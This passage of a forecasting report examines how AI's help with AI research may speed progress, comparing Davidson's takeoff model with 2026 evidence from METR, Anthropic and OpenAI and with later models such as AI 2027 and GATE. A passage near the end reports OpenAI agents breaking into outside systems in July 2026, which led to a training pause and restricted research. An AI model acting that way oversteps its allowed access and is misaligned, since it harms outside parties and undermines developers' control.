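A shortage of data could delay progress even if adoption were immediate, and Davidson considers it a significant limitation that the simulation leaves this out. Lawsuits or publishers could restrict the supply of human writing, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the rarer patterns in the original data. If producing good data required work that only people could do, it would be a bottleneck, and extra AI researchers would help less. But Davidson thinks AI output could eventually be better training material than random text from the internet, in which case AI could also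 speed up research by producing data.

The dates below come from different versions of the model, so each change is best compared with the starting point in its own row.

| Setting | Starting date | Resulting date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap narrowed to 10, final requirement 1e36 | 2044 | Around 2050 | Rough estimate made here |
| Almost no gap, final requirement 1e32 | 2040 | About 2039 | Playground |
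| Same, with wake-up unaffected | 2040 | Late 2036 or 2037 | Edited code |
| Easiest tasks need less compute | 2040 | About 2038 | Edited code |
| λ lowered from 0.7 to 0.1, best-guess inputs | 2040 | 2045 | Playground |
| λ lowered from 0.7 to 0.1, aggressive inputs | 2027 | 2029 | Playground |
| Requirement 3e29, gap 100, software returns 2.5 | 2040 | Mid-2028 | Playground |
| Faster growth in effective compute | 2040 | Late 2034 | *Takeoff speeds update* |
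| Requirement 2e32 | 2040 | 2032 | *Takeoff speeds update* |
| Faster growth and requirement 2e32 | 2040 | Late 2028 | *Takeoff speeds update* |
| One-year delay in using AI for research | 2044 | 2045 or 2046 | Toy-model calculation made here |

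## How strong is the feedback in practice, as of 2026?

AI now does part of the research at the companies that build it, so there are measurements to compare with Davidson's assumptions. By summer 2026, AI had probably raised the total amount of research at the leading companies by less than a factor of two. In Davidson's formulas, this means AI does less than half of research tasks, and more likely less than about 30%. At that level, the research feedback can't keep progress accelerating by itself, but it can still make full automation come sooner.

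### From code to progress

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on single tasks, the increase in total research input, and the increase in the pace of AI progress. Only research input and the pace of progress appear in Davidson's model, and both usually rise much less than you would expect from the figures for code and single tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI writes 80% of a company's code and makes coding three times as fast. If coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, the same coding now takes 10%, so they can do 1.25 times as much work. But research also needs computation for experiments. If salaries make up a third of research spending and the other inputs stay the same, a standard formula that weights inputs by their share of spending gives an 8% rise in total research input. Algorithms then improve about 8% faster at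 first. If better algorithms supply 40% of the growth in effective compute and bigger training runs supply the rest, AI progress speeds up by about 3%.

The 80% matches Anthropic's own claim about how much of its code its AI, Claude, writes, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude produces more code, human review time has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit its overall speed. Davidson's minimum boost, 1/(1−x), follows from the same law, where x is the share of tasks that no longer take any human time.

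*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes another Anthropic figure, that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nobody thinks that Anthropic's research became eight times as fast. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that benchmarks don't show how much AI speeds up AI development either, because they measure what AI can do.

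### Trials and surveys of individual work

The most careful evidence on single tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a reason to distrust the self-reports below.

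The result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include no effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% depending on the context.

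METR considers these figures too low because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI had begun to drop out of the study. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR believes AI helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but describes its new data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

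Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much it helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. The difference arises partly because people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them quick to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days but hardly matters to the project.

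Value is the closer match to research input, but even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is also far from random. When respondents answered the same question for different dates, their median estimate rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, and this upward trend is easier to believe than the size of the estimates.

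### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of their own research, and no outsider has checked most of them.

Anthropic rates AI's involvement in its AI research and development on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from none to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, which means it does large parts under close direction. Claude does none of the measured work with full autonomy.

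Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closer to the quantity in Davidson's model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company writes that AI has made its internal research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This too is a self-assessment, but it puts an upper limit on the gain at a company that also reports that AI writes most of its code.

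OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, they worked fewer hours in total than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The ratio of agent to human workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and not how many researchers those agents could replace.

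OpenAI's data on supervision suggest that the agents could replace far fewer than three researchers for each one employed. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

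METR has also tested what agents achieve without human help, using a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to The Decoder, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that contributors had already heavily optimised, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found some improvements cheaply, but that their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

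*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low fruit. If that is right, running more copies of these agents is less useful than their first discoveries suggest, because they will run out of easy improvements. But NanoGPT is only one small problem, and people have already worked on it an unusual amount. Agents may find more easy improvements in a company's private code.

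### What this means in Davidson's formulas

We can run Davidson's two formulas backwards to ask how many tasks AI must do to produce a given rise in research input. The answers below are calculations made here, with his best guess of −0.5 for ρ, the parameter that sets how far unfinished human tasks hold up the rest:

| Rise in research input | Tasks automated if AI only matches the people it replaces | Tasks automated if AI does unlimited work on its tasks |
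|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% | 6% |
| 1.4 times | 29% | 11% |
| 2 times | 50% | 21% |
| 4 times | 75% | 37% |

If research input has risen less than twofold, AI does less than 50% of research tasks on the first assumption and less than 21% on the second. OpenAI's ratio of agents to people helps show which assumption is more realistic. If an agent-workday is worth as much as a human workday, a company with 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would double its research input by automating about 27% of tasks. If an agent-workday is worth half as much, the figure is about 32%. So for a company that hasn't doubled its research input, a limit of about 30% is more realistic than 50%.

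Anthropic's index is consistent with this picture if only the work that Claude leads counts as automated. Automating that share, 26% of tasks, would multiply research input by 1.35 to 2.5. Counting all the work on which Claude at least collaborates would imply at least a tenfold increase, which Anthropic's Risk Report rules out. Even 26% may be too high, since Davidson counts a task as automated only when AI can replace everyone who does it, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

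A shortage of computing power for experiments would loosen these limits. AI could then do more than half of the thinking without doubling research output, because experiments would take as long as before.

If AI does between 10% and 30% of research tasks today, this level of automation has arrived much earlier than Davidson expected, since his median date for 20% automation is late 2036. The measured feedback is modest, as his model predicts for this stage.

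### Why twice the research isn't twice the progress

The pace of AI progress depends on more than research. Using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the computation in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold. Algorithms then supply about 42% of the growth in effective compute. If research input suddenly doubled and algorithms improved twice as fast, effective compute would grow only 42% faster. With Davidson's penalty for parallel work, the increase would be about 25%. Doubling the pace would take between 3.4 and 6.2 times as much research input, and the gain would fade unless research input kept growing. (All these results are calculated here.)

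This makes the phrase "twice as fast" ambiguous. If Anthropic means that its researchers do less than twice as much work, the limits of 21% and 50% on the share of tasks apply. If it means that its algorithms improve less than twice as fast, and the parallel penalty applies, research input could have grown up to 2.8-fold, and the limits would be 29% and 65%.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Epoch AI's index of 37 benchmarks has risen faster since early 2024. AI could not have contributed much to research then, about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. He adds that a single unusually large training run can produce a jump that companies can't repeat. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large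 acceleration.

### Can researchers do without more experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computation. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies responded as the relative prices of researchers and computation changed. A high σ means that extra thinking can replace experiments. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and whichever is scarcer sets the pace. (Davidson's ρ is another way of writing the same thing for research tasks, and his best guess of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of about 0.67.)

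In their baseline calculation, researchers and computation are strong substitutes. Their alternative, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, gives a σ of about zero. The results differ because the two calculations count experiments differently. Suppose a company's research computation and the largest training run both grow tenfold. Counted in operations, the company has ten times as much capacity for experiments. But if useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest run, it can do no more of them than before. Falling chip prices haven't made such an experiment cheaper either, because the experiment has grown.

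The data aren't good enough to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only rough figures for wages and research computation, and they plan randomised trials to get better ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.

Davidson responds to the worry about experiments by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This is a good reply if small experiments are informative, but it does little to answer Whitfill and Wu's alternative calculation, in which experiments have to grow with the largest training run however efficient the algorithms become.

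Some evidence supports their alternative. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who find that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until someone had enough chips to exploit it. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were building larger systems and rewarded them for it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

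To see how much the dispute matters for partial automation, suppose that thinking accounts for a third of research costs, which is roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of training leading models. If the computation for experiments stays fixed, the usual formula gives these increases in total research input, calculated here:

| σ | Twice as much thinking | Ten times as much thinking |
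|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 times | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.67 | 1.23 times | 1.7 times |
| About 0 | No increase | No increase |

The choice of σ hardly affects the gain from today's AI unless σ is close to zero, because today's AI has at most doubled the amount of thinking. The choice matters much more near full automation, where most of the time savings in Davidson's model occur.

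Even if σ were zero, some feedback would remain, because the supply of chips is growing. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold. If research needs chips and people in fixed proportions, people would eventually become the scarcer input, and AI systems could make up the shortage. Research could then grow at most as fast as the supply of chips.

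### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence into one test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in people, chips or data. They follow an improvement in algorithms around the loop and ask whether it comes back larger or smaller. This takes three numbers:

- *How much extra research improves algorithms.* They estimate that algorithms and research inputs both grow about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of 1. Davidson's returns to software research, 1.25, are a similar ratio.
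- *How much better algorithms improve AI.* On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index that Todd uses, a score rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms is therefore worth about seven points.
- *How much each point on the index adds to research.* They have almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

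Multiplying the three numbers gives the strength of the loop. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself. With the first two numbers as above, that requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this condition.

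To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, in a survey METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. By the arithmetic here, the strength of the loop is then about 0.56.

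The true figure could be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would halve the strength of the loop to 0.28. The poll also asked about people's own work, which is only part of research. If that work makes up a third of research costs, a fourfold gain would give a strength of only 0.19.

The paper's second way to get the missing number is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the benefit of making each one more capable instead of running more copies. Older estimates put that benefit between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, running AI would have to take up at least half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but if it were 10%, the feedback strength would be between about 0.1 and 0.2.

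The threshold of 15% is no firmer than the estimate of 9%. It depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates vary widely. If research inputs still grow threefold a year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold estimate is the most recent, from early 2026, and covers the whole process of building a model rather than only its first stage. If it is right, 9% per point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

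An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If half of the fourfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came with the last four points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude made a better choice than the company's researchers about what to do next in a project 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

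Other evidence points towards weaker feedback. The levelling-off in the NanoGPT contest suggests that spending more on the same agents soon stops producing discoveries. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process, in which case progress would speed up only until the other parts limited it. For instance, if the code that runs on a company's chips already achieves 50% of what the hardware allows, AI research can at most double its speed.

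The finding that the loop can't yet sustain itself is therefore a reasonable best guess about the recent past, but weak evidence about 2027. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What a weak loop can still do

The forecast for full automation doesn't require a loop stronger than 1. People keep adding researchers and chips every year, and a weaker loop amplifies what they add, as in the earlier example where each round of savings was half the size of the one before. In general, a loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of effective compute by 1/(1−s). Applied to the estimates above, this gives the following results, which are calculated here and don't appear in the paper:

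| AI's assumed effect since early 2025 | Strength of the loop | Eventual growth of effective compute | Time to cover ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research four times as productive | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast | 4.4 years |
| Research twice as productive | 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast | 7.2 years |
| People four times as productive, at a third of research costs | 0.19 | 1.2 times as fast | 8.1 years |

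The times in the last column are too short because growth takes a while to reach its new rate. They also assume that the loop gets no stronger, which probably biases them toward being too long. Still, feedback far too weak to cause runaway growth could save two to five years out of ten.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lets us put Davidson's model on the same scale. It separates two ways that better technology strengthens the feedback, by getting more AI research out of each chip and by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The second matters more when there are already plenty of AI copies. With Davidson's curve, his best guesses for ρ and software returns, and unlimited copies, the feedback strength is about 0.22 while AI goes from automating 10% of tasks to 20%, and 0.45 while it goes from 20% to 50%.

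The lower estimates of today's loop, 0.19 and 0.28, are close to what the model gives for AI that does 10% to 20% of research. That agreement is encouraging, but it tests the model only at a stage where the feedback saves little time. Davidson's simulation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which would require the research and spending feedbacks to have a combined average strength of 0.6. No measurement yet shows that the loop will become that strong.

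A stronger feedback loop might also speed up mainly narrow abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities needed in the rest of the economy. AI might get very good at work that a computer can check automatically, such as making code run faster, while its judgment and its ability to learn in new settings improve slowly. Davidson's model doesn't allow for this, because it uses a single scale of effective compute, on which progress in algorithms brings every task closer to automation. Full automation means automating all cognitive tasks, so faster progress in narrow abilities would bring it forward less than the table suggests.

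The spending feedback may begin before AI raises GDP. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors finance further spending because they expect more revenue. Companies can use that money to buy more chips even if the wider economy has barely changed. Davidson ties spending on training runs to GDP, so his model leaves out this more direct route, apart from the surge in investment at wake-up.

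The companies' own safety measures can also interrupt the loop, which Davidson's model doesn't include. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused one important kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted research with Astra, its most advanced model, to more secure computers because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computation allotted to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computation went to other models. Research continued with weaker AI, much as in the earlier calculation where companies always use year-old AI, but the delay was weeks rather than a year.

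## Do later simulations give the feedback as much weight?

AI's help with research generally brings the forecast forward by fewer years in later simulations than in Davidson's. In those that give a date both with and without this help, it saves between about nine months and a little over two years, after allowing for one known bug. In Davidson's central forecast it saves perhaps four to four and a half years, or six to seven if AI's effect on spending is included. Automation also arrives much sooner in the later models, which leaves less time for AI to save, but several revisions to these models have weakened the feedback as well.

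### The speed-ups in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027. To support its dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) modelled when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, though people might still decide what to research.

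Their simpler method extends a trend in AI's time horizon. This is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best people on a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds months for each ability AI still lacks, such as handling very large codebases or working without automatic tests.

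Both methods first calculate how many months it would take to reach a superhuman coder at the 2024 pace of progress, then shorten that time to account for AI's help. In Lifland's median estimates for the time-horizon method, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Half of all AI progress comes from algorithms and half from growth in computation, which AI doesn't speed up, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

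The result depends heavily on how the multiplier grows between those two points, and the code that calculated this growth had a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted the multiplier's gain above one to grow exponentially, which would give a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gave 3.06.

A pseudonymous critic, titotal, noticed the problem by applying the formula to past years. It implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. For earlier and earlier dates, the multiplier in the faulty version keeps shrinking until it falls below one, which would mean that early AI slowed researchers down. In the intended version, only the gain above one shrinks, so the multiplier levels off at one.

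The forecasters accept this point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* but reject most of the others. Fixing the bug delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with earlier corrections, the fix moves Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowers the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

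Most of this 27-month delay came from weakening the feedback. In May 2025, Lifland had already added 13 months by changing how the model handles diminishing returns. In the original version, if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. Lifland replaced this with Davidson's treatment, in which the benefit of a one-off boost fades. That change and the bug fix account for about 22 of the 27 months, though some of the 13 months comes from diminishing returns to human research.

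In the May revision, Lifland also charted his forecasts without AI's help but gave no dates. The formula in the April version is simple enough to calculate dates from his median inputs. With the bug, AI's help cuts the forecast time to 52% of what it would be without that help. With the bug fixed, the figure is 65%. As a check, the same arithmetic reproduces the original time-horizon dates to within about a month.

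| Version of the April 2025 model | Original date | With the bug fixed | Without AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, accelerating trend | January 2027 | Mid-2027 | Summer 2028 |
| Time horizons, steady trend | September 2028 | Mid-2029 | Summer 2031 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | September 2029 | March 2031 |

The last two columns of the first two rows are this report's own calculations. They leave out the slowdown in computing and hiring that the forecasters expect from about 2028. Including it would push the 2031 date later. The March 2031 date comes from a reader who ran the original code without the speed-ups, and September 2029 is the original date plus nine months. With the bug fixed, AI's help saves between 14 and 27 months. That is probably still too high, because the table doesn't include the later correction for diminishing returns.

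The feedback has less effect when the trend is already accelerating, because the wait that AI's help could shorten is already short. Lifland put a 45% probability on time horizons growing faster than exponentially even without AI's help, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings would take less than 45 months in total.

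titotal considers this curve arbitrary and poorly supported by the data. The forecasters reply that they should have given it more weight, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an unlimited time horizon. This is a reasonable argument for some eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time. Those details matter, since switching from the steady trend to the accelerating one saves about two years even with the bug fixed, roughly as much as AI's help saves on the steady trend.

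### Weaker help in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced *AI 2027* in December 2025, has separate stages for coding and for "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a later Superhuman AI Researcher can replace its researchers as well. A third stage covers what happens once AI research no longer needs people.

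With Lifland's median inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031. That is between three and five years later than the old model, depending on which time-horizon trend one uses for the comparison. The group breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for time horizons and other inputs | 1 year |
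| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

The two years come partly from diminishing returns and partly from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The bug explains about half of the reduction in those estimates, and the rest comes from a more cautious way of filling in the values between today's AI and a superhuman coder.

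Weaker feedback arguably also explains part of the delay from experiments. In the old model, software progress depended only on labour. When it also depends on computing power for experiments, AI that writes code faster speeds up only part of the process. Weaker feedback could therefore account for two to three of the five years.

Weakening the feedback adds two years to the timeline, while removing it entirely from the old central run adds only about 19 months. This is possible because the other changes lengthen the timeline, so AI's help can save more time, and because diminishing returns also slow down human researchers. The two-year figure therefore depends on what else changed and doesn't measure how much the remaining feedback contributes. The group does not seem to have published a date for the new model with the feedback switched off.

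Tasks that still need humans also limit coding in the AI Futures Model more than they limit research in Davidson's model. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model sets ρ at about −2 for coding tasks, whereas Davidson's best guess for research is −0.5. In Davidson's formula, automating half of the tasks could raise output at most eightfold with ρ at −0.5, but at most 2.8-fold with ρ at −2.

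An assumption unrelated to the feedback can change the date more than the feedback does. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that replacing his accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR notes that the assumption behind this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave mid-2032 as his median for the Automated Coder and Kokotajlo gave 2030. Neither date is for full automation, because in Davidson's terms a company with an Automated Coder has only partly automated its research. The help it gets from AI while it automates the rest is part of the feedback. With Lifland's inputs, the same model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows within three years. He raises this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's potential to speed up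 chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson's model includes.

### Coding speed as an input

The group updated its forecasts in April 2026 and again in August. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates slightly earlier and added AI company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to time horizons. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers at these companies work with AI. The forecasters trust uplift most, because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long a task it could complete.

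A simplified version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a gain over working without AI (uplift minus one) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 from an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028. The dates below are calculations made here for other values of the first two numbers:

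| Coding uplift today | Time for the gain to double | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |

The range from 1.04 to 4 covers most of the current disagreement. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lowest figure from METR's second trial, as about the minimum. The figure of 4 comes from the Anthropic staff survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also use but consider an overestimate. The date changes by about two and a half years across this range.

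The growth rate is no easier to measure. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months because he also takes into account colleagues who think growth is slower. If staff exaggerate by the same proportion each time, the doubling time may still be about right, but it will be too short if enthusiasm for the newest model makes them exaggerate more.

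Uplift measures how much AI helps, but this method uses it as a gauge of AI's ability, like a benchmark score, so it can't show how much that help brings the date forward. The line reaches 20 on the same date whether past growth in uplift came from AI's help or from bigger training runs. The full AI Futures Model does include an effect of automation on progress, and it uses today's uplift and growth rate to set the point at which AI takes over coding.

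The August revision also corrected a case of double counting. Suppose, for example, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and would grow eightfold without AI's help. The older method assumed that eightfold growth had produced the improvements seen on benchmarks. It then simulated tenfold growth, which made the same benchmarks improve faster than they do. This error makes forecasts too early, and it grows as AI contributes more. Any model that extends recent trends and then adds AI's help can have this error, because those trends already include some of that help.

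The model now also simulates training runs, because a better algorithm is of limited use until someone trains a new AI with it. This delay lowers the model's estimated chance of very rapid progress after coding is automated. Davidson's simulation does not include it.

The forecasters estimate that overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. AI's contribution to software research is further behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

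The August model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 when run with the inputs of Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster. He considers this overconfident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. All the group's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns.

### GATE puts the economy in the loop

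Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) mainly represents the spending feedback. In the model, investment pays for more computation, which makes AI more capable and lets it automate more tasks. Automation raises economic output, which provides more money to invest. With its median settings, GATE dates AGI to 2034, though Epoch AI warns that such results depend on the assumptions and aren't its forecasts.

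The role of AI-driven AI research in GATE is less clear. Research matters in the model because better algorithms are one of the two things that make AI more capable. But the core loop runs through output and investment, and Epoch AI doesn't list AI researchers as a separate link in it. Three optional additions cover uncertainty among investors, the movement of workers between jobs, and "positive externalities" in research, which are benefits to people other than those who paid for it. The last addition therefore seems to concern how much research society pays for, so switching it off wouldn't test the research feedback.

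Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reviewing GATE. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that he, too, lacks a good understanding of how the model accounts for better and faster AI speeding up research. He also couldn't tell how it makes AI a more effective researcher as training runs grow, or how it reduces the returns to software research near their limits. As far as he can tell, its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. GATE's most aggressive standard scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much slower than his median expectation.

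Greenblatt thinks GATE improves on earlier models in showing how companies turn revenue from automation into new chip factories. That makes it useful for judging whether Davidson's spending feedback is realistic. But we can't confidently credit any of the progress towards GATE's 2034 date to research automation, because no published comparison isolates its effect.

### A model simple enough to switch off

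Thomas Kwa of METR built a much smaller model in February 2026, with eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Progress in algorithms depends on people and computation:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of researchers, C is computation, and f is the share of research tasks AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour or computation adds. Dividing L by 1 − f gives Davidson's minimum boost, and running more copies of AI adds nothing beyond that.

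Algorithmic efficiency, S, then improves at a rate proportional to research output divided by S^β. The larger β is, the faster the returns to research diminish. Effective compute is C × S, and it determines automation through a simple rule:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly further growth in effective compute automates the rest. At the middle of METR's range for v, going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes 17 times as much effective compute. The share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, so METR uses 99% as the milestone.

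METR assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research tasks by January 2026 and that algorithms were then becoming five times as efficient each year. It also assumes that growth in computing power and staff slows after 2029. METR gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. In its simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

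Kwa doesn't report a run without AI's help, so this report approximates one from the equations, using the midpoint of every range. The standard version reaches 99% automation in early 2033, close to METR's median. If AI's contribution to research stays at its January 2026 level while everything else grows as before, the date moves to late 2033. The growing help from AI therefore brings 99% automation forward by only about nine months, or about 14 months with labour's importance at the top of METR's range.

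The effect is small because labour has little weight in the research formula. At the midpoint, labour's exponent α is about 0.21, so automating 99% of tasks makes labour a hundred times as productive but raises research output only 2.6-fold. In the same calculation, research output grows about 600-fold by 2035. Growth in computing power contributes a factor of more than 100, automation about three, and extra staff less than two.

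Kwa's sensitivity analysis is consistent with this. The date depends heavily on β and v but little on the weight given to labour. He finds that the date would fall after 2036 only if returns diminished quickly and automation also responded slowly to better AI. He therefore expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

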